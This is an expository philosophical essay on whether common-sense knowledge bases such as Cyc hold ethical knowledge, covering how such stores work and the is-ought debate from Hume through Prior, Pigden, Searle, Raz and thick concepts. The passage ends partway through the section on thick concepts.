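# Do Common-Sense Knowledge Bases Contain Ethical Knowledge?

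## What is being asked of a common-sense knowledge base

A common-sense knowledge base is a large store of everyday facts and rules of thumb, written so that a computer can draw conclusions from them. The best known is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in Austin, Texas, in 1984. Hiltzik's *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (2001), a Los Angeles Times profile of the project, ends with Lenat discussing HAL, the computer that kills its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders not to lie to the crew but also to lie to them about the mission, and in Lenat's view this conflict led it to kill them. He said nobody had ever told HAL that killing is worse than lying, "but we've told Cyc."

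In the profile, Lenat also asked whether anyone would let a robot around the house if it did not understand the relative value of a moth and a baby. He said that Cyc has long-range and short-range goals, though it does not "care" about things in the sense that people do.

These remarks concern different things. Telling Cyc that killing is worse than lying adds a sentence to a store. A parent wants the household robot to behave well, and a robot could presumably have the right sentence in its memory and still step on the baby. Whether a knowledge base holds ethical knowledge depends a good deal on whether one means stored sentences or behaviour, and knowing how such a store works helps to separate the two.

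### The parts of a knowledge base

A common-sense knowledge base is made up of assertions, each a single statement. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave examples: a sleeping person cannot eat; other people's noses are normally visible and their hearts are not; half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Nobody bothers to write such things down for other people. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, an early paper on the project, defined common sense as what an encyclopedia would assume its readers already knew.

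Cyc's builders write assertions in a formal language called CycL. LessWrong's page on Cyc has a simple example, which means that Douglas Lenat is an AI researcher:

`(#$isa #$DouglasLenat #$AIResearcher)`

A rule contains variables, so it covers any number of cases. One basic rule in Cyc is that if a thing belongs to a group, and that group is part of a larger group, the thing also belongs to the larger group. For example, a sand cat is a feline and felines are mammals, so a sand cat is a mammal.

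Almost all of these statements are true only by default: they hold until something more specific overrides them. For example, you cannot see people's hearts, except during heart surgery. Cyc's builders at first gave each assertion a numerical degree of certainty, but they dropped the scheme because it became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc now collects arguments for and against an answer and ranks them. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, there is an argument for each language, and Cyc ranks the argument for Basque higher because it is more specific.

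The inference engine is the program that derives further statements from the assertions. Lenat and Marcus walk through one derivation. A person sees their daughter take her first step; is the person smiling? Six rules of thumb bear on the question:

- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
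- Finding out that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes a person happy.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

The engine starts by assuming that the person is *not* smiling. It then combines statements two at a time (daughters are children, so people love their daughters, so this person loves this daughter) and reaches a contradiction after about six more steps. This contradiction is a strong argument that the person is smiling, but not a proof, because every rule in the chain has exceptions. The chain also serves as the explanation if somebody asks why.

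"People love their children" describes what people do without implying that they ought to do it. An inference engine could apply this assertion thousands of times even if the knowledge base contained nothing about the duties of parents.

Cyc also needs a way to hold contradictory statements, such as that Dracula was a vampire and that there are no vampires. Hiltzik explains that its builders put each assertion in a microtheory, a named context within which a group of assertions counts as true. The first statement goes into a fictional context and the second into one for the physical world. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts, according to Lenat and Marcus, including contexts for particular times and cultures and for what a person or group believes. In a talk roughly transcribed by the blogger h3athrow in *South by Southwest 2003 X* (2003), Lenat said that his team had to give up on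 making the whole knowledge base consistent. The design would therefore allow Cyc to hold a pacifist's morality in one microtheory and a duellist's in another.

The word "contains" is ambiguous here because a knowledge base can imply statements that it doesn't list. Cyc's builders try to write as few assertions as they can and let the inference engine derive the rest. Instead of writing a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons", they entered one assertion that professions are mostly separate, plus a thousand or so about which profession is a kind of which. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning could then produce tens of billions of new conclusions. Someone could search the list of assertions for "murder is wrong", find nothing, and still not know whether the statement follows from others on the list.

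Conversely, a statement may follow logically from the knowledge base, yet the system may never find it. Around 2013 Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, switched off its general theorem prover, which had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. Cyc relies instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, each quick at one sort of problem. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist who spent two and a half hours with an early version, told Hiltzik that it got stuck searching when he asked whether people can run. Cycorp's programmers later told him that they had fixed the flaw.

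### Cyc and two later stores

Lenat began the work at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium. The expert systems of the day, programs that gave advice in one narrow field, failed when a question required ordinary knowledge. A medical program, asked what was wrong with a rusting car, was likely to answer "measles". To fix this, Lenat and colleagues planned in 1985 to spend the coming decade building a large base of "real world facts and heuristics". After ten years and about a hundred person-years of labor, they had written about a million assertions by hand, covering roughly 100,000 concepts. The consortium then spun the project off as Cycorp.

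By the time of the HAL remark, the knowledge base had 1.4 million assertions and had taken about 500 person-years and $50 million to build. Cycorp's staff of 65 included about 20 philosophers. LessWrong's page gives 5 million assertions for 2012. Lenat and Marcus, writing a month before Lenat's death in August 2023, reported tens of millions of assertions, nearly all of them general rules, after 2,000 person-years of work. These figures may not all count the same thing, and Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring.

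Opinions of Cyc differ sharply. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it a magnificent experiment in using logic to capture "what happens in the world". Liu, in *Cyc*, a self-described obituary for the project, finds no evidence of general intelligence after 30 million rules and $200 million. Even if Liu is right, the knowledge base could contain many moral statements or none.

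Liu's complaint about secrecy matters more here. Cyc is proprietary, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) notes that this makes it hard to say how extensive its knowledge base is. Cycorp released a small public portion, OpenCyc, in 2002, enlarged it over the following decade and withdrew it in 2017. It also licensed a fuller version to research groups. Anyone checking what Lenat said he had entered into Cyc has to rely on these partial releases and on the samples that Cycorp's staff have published.

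ConceptNet is much more open. It grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, an MIT Media Lab project that ran from 1999 to 2016 and invited volunteers on the web to enter simple English sentences in response to prompts. More than 15,000 people contributed over a million facts, which researchers turned into a network of concepts joined by labelled links. For example, the link *used for* joins "knife" to "cutting".

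Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published ATOMIC, a collection of if-then statements about everyday events, in 2019. Paid crowd workers read a short description of an event, such as one person complimenting another, and wrote what the first person probably wanted, how the other would feel and what was likely to happen next. So if the contents of these knowledge bases reflect anyone's values, they reflect those of quite different people, salaried philosophers and logicians in one case and volunteers and paid crowd workers in the others.

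### Four things that "contains ethics" can mean

Someone who says that a knowledge base contains ethics might mean that it holds facts relevant to moral decisions, that it records what laws and people forbid, that it states what is right and wrong, or that it makes a machine behave well.

**A plain fact.** "A pistol can kill." In logical notation:

`∀x (Pistol(x) → CanKill(x))`

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and the arrow means "if ... then", so the line means that for every x, if x is a pistol, then x can kill. Anyone deciding whether to leave a pistol within a child's reach needs this fact, and so does anyone planning a murder.

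**A report of a norm.** "Texas law forbids murder."

`Forbids(TexasLaw, Murder)`

This states a relation between a body of law and a type of act. One can check it in the Texas penal code, and a person who thinks the law is mistaken can accept the statement without changing their mind about the law. Reports of custom and opinion, such as "most Texans think murder wrong", also belong here.

**A normative claim.** "Murder is wrong."

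`∀a (Murder(a) → Wrong(a))`

Here the speaker condemns murder in his or her own voice. On paper the line has exactly the same shape as the one about pistols, and an inference engine would treat the two alike. Given that some act was a murder, the engine derives that the act was wrong, just as it derives that some object can kill. The whole difference sits in the word `Wrong`, and the engine has no access to what that word means beyond the other assertions in which it appears. Replace it everywhere with a meaningless label and every derivation goes through as before. (The same is true of `Pistol`, to be fair.)

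Logicians sometimes write claims about obligation with an operator, O, read as "it ought to be that". Standard versions of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, include a rule that whatever is obligatory is also permitted, but they don't include a list of obligations, so somebody has to supply one.

In Cyc the line between a report and a normative claim can come down to where an assertion sits. Write `ist(c, P)` for "P is true in context c". Then the following is a report:

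`ist(TexasLaw, ∀a (Murder(a) → Forbidden(a)))`

The knowledge base contains a complete normative sentence, but the sentence counts as true only within the context of Texas law, much as Dracula is a vampire only within his story. For it to count as true in the real-world context, someone has to add a rule that carries it over, and adding that rule amounts to endorsing the law on this point.

Published samples from Cyc suggest that its builders did not always distinguish between reporting a custom and recommending it. One of Lenat's examples from 1995 is that eye contact is not socially required in conversation while driving a car. The word "socially" makes this look like a report of a custom. Lenat and Marcus mention standing up to cheer, which is right for football games and wrong for lectures. They call this "advice", which sounds more like the speaker's own recommendation.

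**A goal.** Here the example is a machine that avoids killing. Picture a robot with a set A of actions open to it and a knowledge base KB. Its program might contain these two steps:

`A′ := {a ∈ A : KB ⊬ KillsSomeone(a)}`

`carry out the action in A′ that best completes the task`

The symbol ⊬ means "does not allow one to derive". The program removes every action from which the engine can derive a death, then picks from what remains. Both lines are instructions, so nobody can call them false, contradict them, or use them as premises in an argument.

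The filter also works with a knowledge base that contains only plain facts, as long as the program can derive from them that firing a pistol at someone may kill them. It does not need a statement that killing is wrong. If the knowledge base does contain that statement but the program has no filter, the machine will answer "wrong" when asked about murder and otherwise do whatever its program selects. If the filter is reversed to keep only the lethal actions, an assassin can use the same knowledge base.

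A goal stored in a knowledge base, such as `HasGoal(Robot, AvoidKilling)`, affects the robot's behavior only if somebody has written the control program to read it and act on it. Planning programs do often store their goals as data, but the entry itself is just a statement of fact about the robot, and it could be false. In the science-fiction novel *Turing Option*, a robot has a massive knowledge base called CYC-9 but never uses its common sense, because its programmer gave top priority to the lowest-level goals. He repairs the robot by resetting the priorities, without adding any knowledge.

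Lenat's remark about HAL begins with a sentence that his team encoded and ends with the crew surviving. The sentence could report what people think or make a normative claim, depending on the encoding, while the crew's survival depends on a goal. His later paper with Marcus also mixes statements and goals to some extent. One of its sixteen requirements for a trustworthy AI is that it be "explicitly ethical". Such a system should *follow* a core of principles, including not lying and not causing physical or emotional harm, and should keep its promises, which concerns goals. Its current body of ethics should also be open to inspection by everyone it affects, which concerns statements. Lenat and Marcus expect people never to agree on the core and would let different contexts revise it. They also say that Cyc has "engineering solutions" for all sixteen requirements, and they describe several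 at length, including those for speed, context and exceptions, but they describe none for the ethical requirement.

### What different kinds of evidence can decide

Nobody disputes that Cyc holds plain facts about people and weapons. Whether such facts alone could imply duties is a question for philosophical argument. If they could, a knowledge base with tens of millions of facts might contain a lot of ethical knowledge that nobody entered. Philosophical argument can also settle whether some apparently factual words carry an evaluation ("murder" is a likely example, since not every killing counts as one), but not what people actually entered into Cyc.

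Inspecting the released contents of a common-sense knowledge base can show which kinds of assertion it contains and in which contexts they hold, but not what the unreleased part contains. Fieldwork among the builders and audits of the contents for bias can reveal a slant that a line-by-line reading may miss, because a knowledge base made up entirely of true statements can still favor one view through what its writers chose to include and how they worded it. Such evidence can show that values shaped the knowledge base without showing that it contains any normative claims.

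A different check is to trace the premises behind a working moral reasoning system's verdict and see whether they came from the common-sense knowledge base or a researcher added them for the purpose. Experiments that ran on Cyc's own contents are the most direct example, and probably the closest thing to a test of Lenat's claim.

Collections of moral opinion are reports of norms on a very large scale. These collections, and models trained on them, can show how well past judgments predict new ones, which is a separate question from whether the judgments are correct. Tests of language models are most relevant to goals, because researchers can compare a model's statements about right and wrong with its later behavior. Unlike Cyc, however, a language model is not a store of separate assertions, so the results apply to knowledge bases only by analogy.

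## Philosophical argument: whether facts can entail duties

Doubts about whether facts can entail duties usually start from a paragraph in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume complained that every writer on morality he had read started with ordinary claims about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then moved without warning to claims joined by "ought" and "ought not". He thought that "ought" expressed a new relation, so the writer should explain how it could follow from statements "entirely different from it".

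Later philosophers summarized this in the slogan "no ought from is". As a thesis about logic, it means no set of descriptive claims, however large, entails a normative claim. If the thesis is true, Cyc's tens of millions of rules about the everyday world imply no duties unless somebody also entered a normative claim, but if it is false, they could imply duties nobody has noticed.

Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, reads Hume as making a point about deduction in general. The logic Hume knew dealt mainly with syllogisms, two-premise arguments like the one showing that a sand cat is a mammal. The conclusion of a valid syllogism never contains a term that the premises lack. So "I ought to do X" does not follow from "God commands me to do X" alone. One has to add the premise "if God commands me to do something, I ought to do it", which is a moral principle.

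### Prior's counterexample

Modern logic permits many inferences that are not syllogisms. In 1949 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior had defended Hume's thesis. Prior (1960), in *The autonomy of ethics*, took the defence back and offered counterexamples, of which this is the best known:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

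The inference is valid, because from any statement A one may infer "A or B", whatever B is. The question is whether the conclusion counts as normative. If it does, a plain fact about tea has entailed a normative claim, and Hume's thesis is false. If it does not, then it is a descriptive claim, and we can combine it with a second descriptive claim, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. Together they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. That is normative if anything is, so the thesis is false again. (The second premise happens to be untrue, but this has no bearing on whether the argument is valid.)

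One could call the "either … or" sentence mixed and restrict the thesis to purely descriptive premises and purely normative conclusions. The thesis would then not cover mixed sentences, and a knowledge base full of if-then rules could produce many of them.

In reply, Pigden first points out that the same rule of logic lets us infer "either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" from the fact that tea-drinking is common in England. Nobody would conclude that one can learn about hedgehogs by studying tea. The inference would be just as valid with any other clause in place of the one about hedgehogs.

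He makes this precise with a test. An expression in the conclusion of a valid inference occurs *vacuously* if replacing it throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type leaves the inference valid. "Ought to be shot" occurs vacuously in Prior's conclusion, since the inference would stay valid with "are hedgehogs" or "ought not to be shot" in its place.

Another of Prior's examples looks harder to dismiss. It starts from the premise that undertakers are church officers and concludes that if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. Prior did not regard the two "oughts" as vacuous, because the inference fails if we replace only one of them. Pigden replaces both at once, and the new conclusion, "if church officers are hedgehogs, undertakers are hedgehogs", still follows from the premise.

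Using this test, Pigden proves that logic is *conservative*, meaning that a predicate that does not appear in the premises can appear in the conclusion of a valid inference only vacuously. His short proof starts from the definition of validity: an inference is valid if no interpretation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. An interpretation fixes, among other things, which objects each predicate applies to.

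1. Suppose that the premises never mention the predicate F, that the conclusion does, and that the inference is valid.
2. Suppose also that F is not vacuous. Then there is some predicate G that ruins the inference when we put it in F's place. So under some interpretation the premises are true and the altered conclusion is false.
3. Change that interpretation in one respect: let F apply to exactly the things that G applies to.
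4. The premises are still true, because they do not mention F. The original conclusion now has the same truth value as the altered one, so it is false.
5. The original inference was therefore invalid after all, which contradicts the first supposition.

The proof works whether or not F is a moral word. Pigden readily accepts this. He holds that ethics is independent of other subjects in the same way that talk about hedgehogs is, and that the gap between "is" and "ought" is no evidence that moral claims are anything other than ordinary statements.

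### A person, a pistol and a licence

Here is a knowledge base with five assertions.

1. `Pistol(P1)`
   P1 is a pistol.
2. `∀y (Pistol(y) → CanKill(y))`
   Pistols can kill.
3. `Carries(Dana, P1)`
   Dana carries P1.
4. `¬HasLicence(Dana)`
   Dana has no licence.
5. `∀x ∀y ((Carries(x, y) ∧ Pistol(y) ∧ ¬HasLicence(x)) → BreaksLaw(x))`
   Anyone who carries a pistol without a licence breaks the law.

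An inference engine can derive that P1 can kill (from 1 and 2) and that Dana breaks the law (from 1, 3, 4 and 5). Can it derive `ActsWrongly(Dana)`?

Two interpretations can agree about Dana, the pistol, the licence and the law, but differ in that `ActsWrongly` applies to Dana in one and to nobody in the other. All five assertions are true in both, because none of them contains `ActsWrongly`. The conclusion is true in one and false in the other, so it does not follow from the assertions.

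We can add facts: the pistol is loaded, Dana is drunk, there is a toddler in the room, people have died in just this way, and the penalty is a year in prison. Each addition rules out some ways the world might be, and a person reading the list would soon have an opinion about Dana. But as long as the additions do not mention `ActsWrongly` and do not contradict each other, we can take any interpretation that makes them all true and move Dana into or out of `ActsWrongly`, and they will all remain true, no matter how many there are.

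The five assertions do entail some sentences with the moral word in them. One is "Dana breaks the law or acts wrongly", which is Prior's tea example again. Another has the form of his undertaker example:

`∀x (BreaksLaw(x) → ActsWrongly(x)) → ActsWrongly(Dana)`

In the sentence "If everyone who breaks the law acts wrongly, then Dana acts wrongly," both uses of "wrongly" are vacuous by Pigden's test. The sentence is still useful to someone building a knowledge base, because its first half, added as a sixth assertion, would let the engine derive that Dana acts wrongly. Someone who thinks that the licensing law is tyrannical and that defying it is never wrong could instead add the opposite rule, which is equally consistent with the first five assertions, and the engine would derive that Dana does not act wrongly.

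Several features of real knowledge bases complicate this.

In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, including that Dana acts wrongly and that she does not. Such conclusions would be worthless, and Cyc keeps most contradictory statements in separate microtheories anyway.

**Defaults.** Pigden's proof covers standard logic and some weaker systems, whereas Cyc mostly weighs arguments that have exceptions. The result probably still mostly holds, since an engine needs at least one rule mentioning `ActsWrongly` before it can argue for or against someone's acting wrongly. The exception is a database that treats whatever it cannot derive as false. It would conclude from the five lines that Dana does *not* act wrongly, and the same about every murderer in its records. I would not call that ethical knowledge, but a user could easily mistake it for a moral judgment.

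**Reports of opinion.** Suppose we add that Dana's neighbours think she acts wrongly:

`ist(NeighboursBeliefs, ActsWrongly(Dana))`

The moral word now appears in the premises, so the theorem as stated does not exclude it from the conclusion. The inference still fails because the word appears only within a claim about what the neighbours believe, and they could all be mistaken. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden points out that "X believes that P" does not imply P, and that the logic of belief resembles the logic of obligation in this respect.

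"Fritz is a bachelor" seems to entail "Fritz has no wife", although the word "wife" does not appear in the premise. Pigden answers that the inference follows from the meanings of the words and becomes logically valid once we add "no bachelor has a wife". Some moral word might have a factual definition of this kind, or some factual word might have a moral element in its meaning, as "murder" may. Philosophers can argue over whether any such definition is correct, but either way an inference engine can use it only if someone enters it.

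This also limits what the theorem tells us about morality. Pigden stresses that his result leaves open whether wrongness consists in certain plain facts, as water consists of H₂O. *Grounding the Autonomy of Ethics* argues that what matters to moral philosophers is whether non-ethical facts fully *ground* ethical ones, which is a question of metaphysics rather than logic. Even if they do, a knowledge base that contains a thousand facts about H₂O but doesn't include the fact that H₂O is water cannot answer a question about water. In the same way, a knowledge base could contain the facts that make Dana's conduct wrong without containing the fact that it is wrong.

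### Logics of obligation and later barrier results

So far "acts wrongly" has been an ordinary predicate. Logicians who use the operator O, "it ought to be that", often treat it as part of the logic, like "and" or "not", and Pigden's first proof does not apply to O when it is treated this way. In standard deontic logic, whatever is logically true is also obligatory. It therefore follows from the five lines about Dana, or from no premises at all, that it ought to be that Dana either carries P1 or does not.

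Pigden regards such obligations as nonsense. He would list the principles of deontic logic as extra premises that people can dispute, partly because some moral systems violate them. Martin Luther, for instance, held that God necessarily foreknows every human act, so no act could have been otherwise. He also held that some of these acts are forbidden. Someone can think Luther was wrong without thinking he contradicted himself.

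For those who want to keep deontic logic, Pigden describes a much longer proof by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. It assumes that the logic has no built-in principle connecting what is inside the O with what is outside it. Under that assumption, if O appears in the conclusion but not in the premises, replacing any predicate inside the O with any other leaves the inference valid. Someone who derived a sentence about a duty to smite the godless from plain facts could also derive the corresponding sentence about the godly. Similarly, plain facts would give Dana no more of a duty to leave the pistol at home than to carry it.

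Gillian Russell and Greg Restall took a more general approach in *Barriers to Implication* (2010), comparing Hume's thesis with other familiar limits on inference: particular cases do not entail a universal claim, the past does not entail the future, and how things are does not entail how they must be. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell then derived all of these limits from one theorem, along with a barrier for sentences containing words like "I" and "here".

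The method classifies sentences by how they can become false, rather than by the words they contain. "Every pistol in the house is unloaded" is universal because it can go from true to false when another pistol arrives. "P1 is unloaded" is not universal because another pistol's arrival doesn't affect whether it is true. To identify normative sentences, the method keeps the facts fixed and changes the standards, meaning which possible situations count as acceptable. Such a change can make a true normative sentence false, but not a true descriptive one.

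The theorem then follows almost at once. When the descriptive premises are true, changing the standards can make the normative conclusion false while leaving the premises true, so the premises do not entail the conclusion. The argument fails only if the premises are so strong that no available change of standards makes the conclusion false, and Russell includes this exception in the theorem.

She needs the exception because of the principle that "ought" implies "can". By this principle, if Dana cannot be in Austin and Boston at the same moment, it is not the case that she ought to be. The premise is a plain fact, but the conclusion appears to be normative. In *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, Vranas (2010) raised a related case against the earlier version of the result, arguing that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory", so Hume's thesis as usually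 stated is false.

I think Vranas is right about the thesis as literally stated, at least for anyone who accepts that logic of obligation, but this makes little difference to a knowledge base. The exceptions concern acts that nobody could perform and outcomes that nobody could prevent, and a household robot never has to choose between those. Facts still do not entail duties about acts that are both possible and avoidable.

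Another limit is that which sentences count as normative depends on the logic one starts with. Russell thinks the barrier will usually still hold under a different logic, and that the greater danger is an implausible or useless classification. The dispute is not over. Her list of philosophers who have rejected some form of Hume's thesis is nearly as long as her list of those who have defended some form of it, and Prior and the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe appear on both.

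### Searle's promise

The American philosopher John Searle attacked Hume's thesis from a different direction, with an example that has none of the artificiality of Prior's. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, argued from the words of a promise to a duty in five steps:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith the money.
3. In doing so, Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay.
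4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle granted that the steps need additional premises, but argued that none of these is moral. The step from 1 to 2 requires the fact that saying such words in suitable conditions counts as promising, and the fact that the conditions held, meaning that Jones spoke English, meant what he said and was not drugged, hypnotised or acting in a play. The step from 2 to 3 requires only the definition of a promise. The last two steps rest on what Searle took to be tautologies: whoever undertakes an obligation has one, and people ought to do what they are obliged to do, other things being equal.

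The phrase "other things being equal" drew immediate criticism. In *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'*, Thomson and Thomson (1964) criticized the last two steps of the argument. In Pigden's reconstruction, their objection is that the phrase conceals a moral premise, because other things are equal only if no weightier duty intervenes, such as saving a relative who will die without the money. Searle held that the condition is met unless somebody actually has a reason to the contrary, and that the phrase could in any case be moved into the conclusion, giving "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden thinks this second move answers the Thomsons' objection, since the qualified conclusion is still a substantive moral claim.

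Cyc's default rules include the same proviso, so an inference engine could carry out Searle's derivation by chaining these rules. It would still need rules about which considerations override a promise, and many of those rules would be moral.

Other critics objected to different steps. Sikora (1975) accepted that a promise creates at least a provisional obligation, but denied that facts alone can settle whether someone has made a promise. On this view, step 2 already contained the "ought".

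### Brute facts and institutions

Searle's explanation of why the derivation works depends on a distinction between brute facts and institutional facts. Lorini and Żełaniec, in *The Background of Constitutive Rules*, trace the idea of an institutional fact to Anscombe's essay "On Brute Facts" of 1958. Her example was a grocer's bill. I ordered potatoes, the grocer delivered them and sent a bill. My owing him money is not some further event, alongside the ordering and delivering. Given the practice of buying and selling, and nothing odd in the circumstances, those facts amount to my owing him money. (If we were all making an amateur film, they would not.)

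Anscombe called the ordering and delivering brute *relative to* the debt. "Delivery" in turn describes a more basic fact, that a man left a sack of potatoes at my house. Each step from a more basic fact to the next depends on normal circumstances that nobody could list in full.

This helps Searle up to a point, because "Jones owes Smith five dollars" looks like a fact and also seems to contain a duty. But Anscombe herself was suspicious of any further, specifically moral "ought" on top of the debt. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she proposed dropping the moral senses of "ought" and "obligation" if people could, because she believed they were left over from an earlier conception of ethics that most people no longer held.

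Searle developed the idea into a theory of rules. *Constitutive Rules* distinguishes rules that regulate an existing activity, as table manners regulate eating, from constitutive rules, which create a new activity, as the rules of chess create checkmate. Institutional facts exist only within systems of constitutive rules. On this account, promising is an institution, and anyone who uses its vocabulary seriously has already invoked its rules, including the rule that promises are binding.

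The best-known reply, which goes back to the British philosopher R. M. Hare, is that the "ought" then holds only inside the institution. Pigden illustrates this with chess and a duel. If Carlsen puts Anand in check, it follows only that, *according to the rules of chess*, Anand ought to deal with the check. In 1829 the Earl of Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, of plotting against English liberties, and Wellington challenged him. An argument that copies Searle's five steps almost line for line shows that, by the rules of duelling, Winchelsea ought to have apologised or fought. Many people at the time understood those rules and used the word "challenge" correctly, yet thought duelling barbaric.

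The same is possible with promises, though less common. The radical philosopher William Godwin argued in 1793 that a promise never gives anyone a reason to act, because we ought to do what is just even if we haven't promised to, and ought not to do what is unjust even if we have. His position is eccentric, but he clearly knew what a promise was. So "one ought to keep one's promises" cannot be true merely by definition, though "by the rules of promising, one ought to keep one's promises" can.

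Searle had partly anticipated this. He distinguished questions asked inside an institution from questions about whether to have it, and thought that "ought one to keep one's promises?", asked from inside, is as empty as "are triangles three-sided?". He later answered parallels such as duelling by claiming that obligation requires consent, and Winchelsea had not consented to anything. Pigden replies that people throughout history have believed they had obligations, to parents or to kings, that they never agreed to. *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics* (Butchard and D'Amico, 2018) argues that Searle's broader case was not as bad as critics sometimes claim. On the narrow point, though, I think Hare and Pigden have the stronger argument. A knowledge base could contain the complete rules of duelling, and nobody would infer that its builders approved of duelling.

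### Speaking from the law's point of view

"Ought according to the rules" is not necessarily just a report of what some people think. Searle considered the objection that an anthropologist could run through the derivation and conclude only that "according to them" Jones ought to pay. He answered that one can always construct such a reported version, but that this does not make the original a report.

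The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the term *detached* for statements about what someone ought to do from a point of view that the speaker does not necessarily share. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he imagined telling a vegetarian friend at dinner that he should not eat a certain dish because it contains meat. The speaker is telling his friend what follows from the vegetarian point of view, though he eats meat and sees nothing wrong with the dish. He is also not reporting anyone's opinion, since the friend has not noticed the meat and may have no opinion about the dish. Raz thought that lawyers and law teachers make detached statements all the time. For example, a solicitor who considers a tax unjust can still correctly tell her client that he ought to pay it by Friday.

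Cyc's contexts suit detached statements very well. Suppose that a context for local law contains the licensing rule in the form of an "ought". Given the facts about Dana, the engine can then derive

`ist(LocalLaw, Ought(Dana, LeavePistolAtHome))`

even if no legislator, judge or programmer has ever thought about Dana. This is more than a list of recorded opinions, because the engine can work out what the law requires in new cases. Such a context could hold expert knowledge of a normative system. A solicitor who despises the system could have exactly the same knowledge, and so could a criminal looking for loopholes.

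To get from there to an unqualified "Dana ought to leave the pistol at home", somebody has to do one of two things. The first is to supply a bridging moral premise, for example:

`∀x ∀a (ist(LocalLaw, Ought(x, a)) → Ought(x, a))`

An argument from facts to duties can use a premise such as "people ought to do whatever the law requires." Some laws are bad, so this premise is implausible as it stands, and a careful builder of a moral reasoning system would add exceptions. Some builders supply premises of this general kind as moral axioms, which later data is not allowed to overturn. The logic cannot provide a warrant for them. *Is/Ought Fallacy* (2018) reports that some philosophers think Hume's problem was always about warrant. In their view, an argument from facts to duties may be valid, but nobody is entitled to the conclusion without being entitled to the premise that connects them.

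The other way is to accept the institution's rules, which in a knowledge base means putting them straight into the context for the real world. The knowledge base then contains no separate assertion that people ought to obey the law or keep their promises. The engine infers "Jones ought to pay" directly from "Jones promised", as most of us do.

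## Philosophical argument: factual words that also evaluate

Pigden's theorem applies when the premises contain no moral words, but it isn't always obvious which words are moral. "Wrong" and "ought" are moral words. Police use "murder", "terrorist" and "victim" in their files as if they were plain descriptions, but people rarely call someone a terrorist without condemning him. If such words express values, someone who meant to enter only facts into a knowledge base may have entered values too.

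### Rude and lewd

A *thick* concept both describes and evaluates. The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). His examples included treachery, brutality, courage and promise, the last of which is also central to Searle's argument. He contrasted them with thin concepts such as good, bad, right and ought. Calling an act bad tells the listener almost nothing about it, whereas calling it selfish also tells them that someone put himself ahead of others. Williams described thick concepts as "guided by the world", because the facts determine whether they apply, and "action-guiding", because people often have a reason to act when they do apply.

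The British philosopher Philippa Foot had already used a thick word against Hume's thesis in 1958. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives her inference as follows:

- This act causes offence by indicating lack of respect.
- Therefore, this act is rude.

Foot held that nobody could consistently accept the premise and deny the conclusion. The premise looks like a plain fact about people's reactions, but calling something "rude" condemns it, just as calling it "bad" does, so a fact seems to entail a condemnation.

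R. M. Hare replied that the same reasoning proves too much. He made the point with ethnic slurs, and the encyclopedia substitutes "lewd":

- This act is an overt sexual display.
- Therefore, it is lewd.
- Therefore, it is bad in a certain way.

Many people would accept the first line and reject the last without contradicting themselves, so one of the two steps must fail. The same is true for "rude". A defender of Foot can answer that someone who avoids the word "lewd" is like someone who admits that these are dried plums but won't call them prunes, even though they are. The disagreement is then about whether the badness is part of the word's meaning.

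### Where the evaluation sits

Hare thought that a thick word such as "selfish" has a description and an evaluation, and that the two are separable. The description is more firmly attached to the word. If admirers of free markets started using "selfish" as praise, we would still understand them, but we would be lost if they used it to describe generous acts. With "good", the evaluation is more firmly attached.

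If Hare is right, a knowledge base can store the descriptive half of "murder" and leave out the rest:

`∀a (Murder(a) ↔ (KillsPerson(a) ∧ Deliberate(a) ∧ Unlawful(a)))`

The double arrow means "if and only if". Nothing on the right-hand side expresses condemnation, since `Unlawful` means only that some body of law forbids something. In the same way, a terrorist would be someone who attacks civilians to frighten a population for political ends, and a victim would be someone harmed by an event or another person. The condemnation or sympathy would come from the people who use the English words.

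The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that a word's description of an act cannot always be separated from its evaluation of the act. He imagined a close-knit community with its own word for some virtue, and an outsider who does not grasp what its members admire. If a neutral description settled which acts the word covered, the outsider could learn that description and predict how the members would classify new cases. McDowell thought the outsider could not do this. Giving a classmate a nickname and starving a dog can both be cruel, but it is hard to say what else they have in common.

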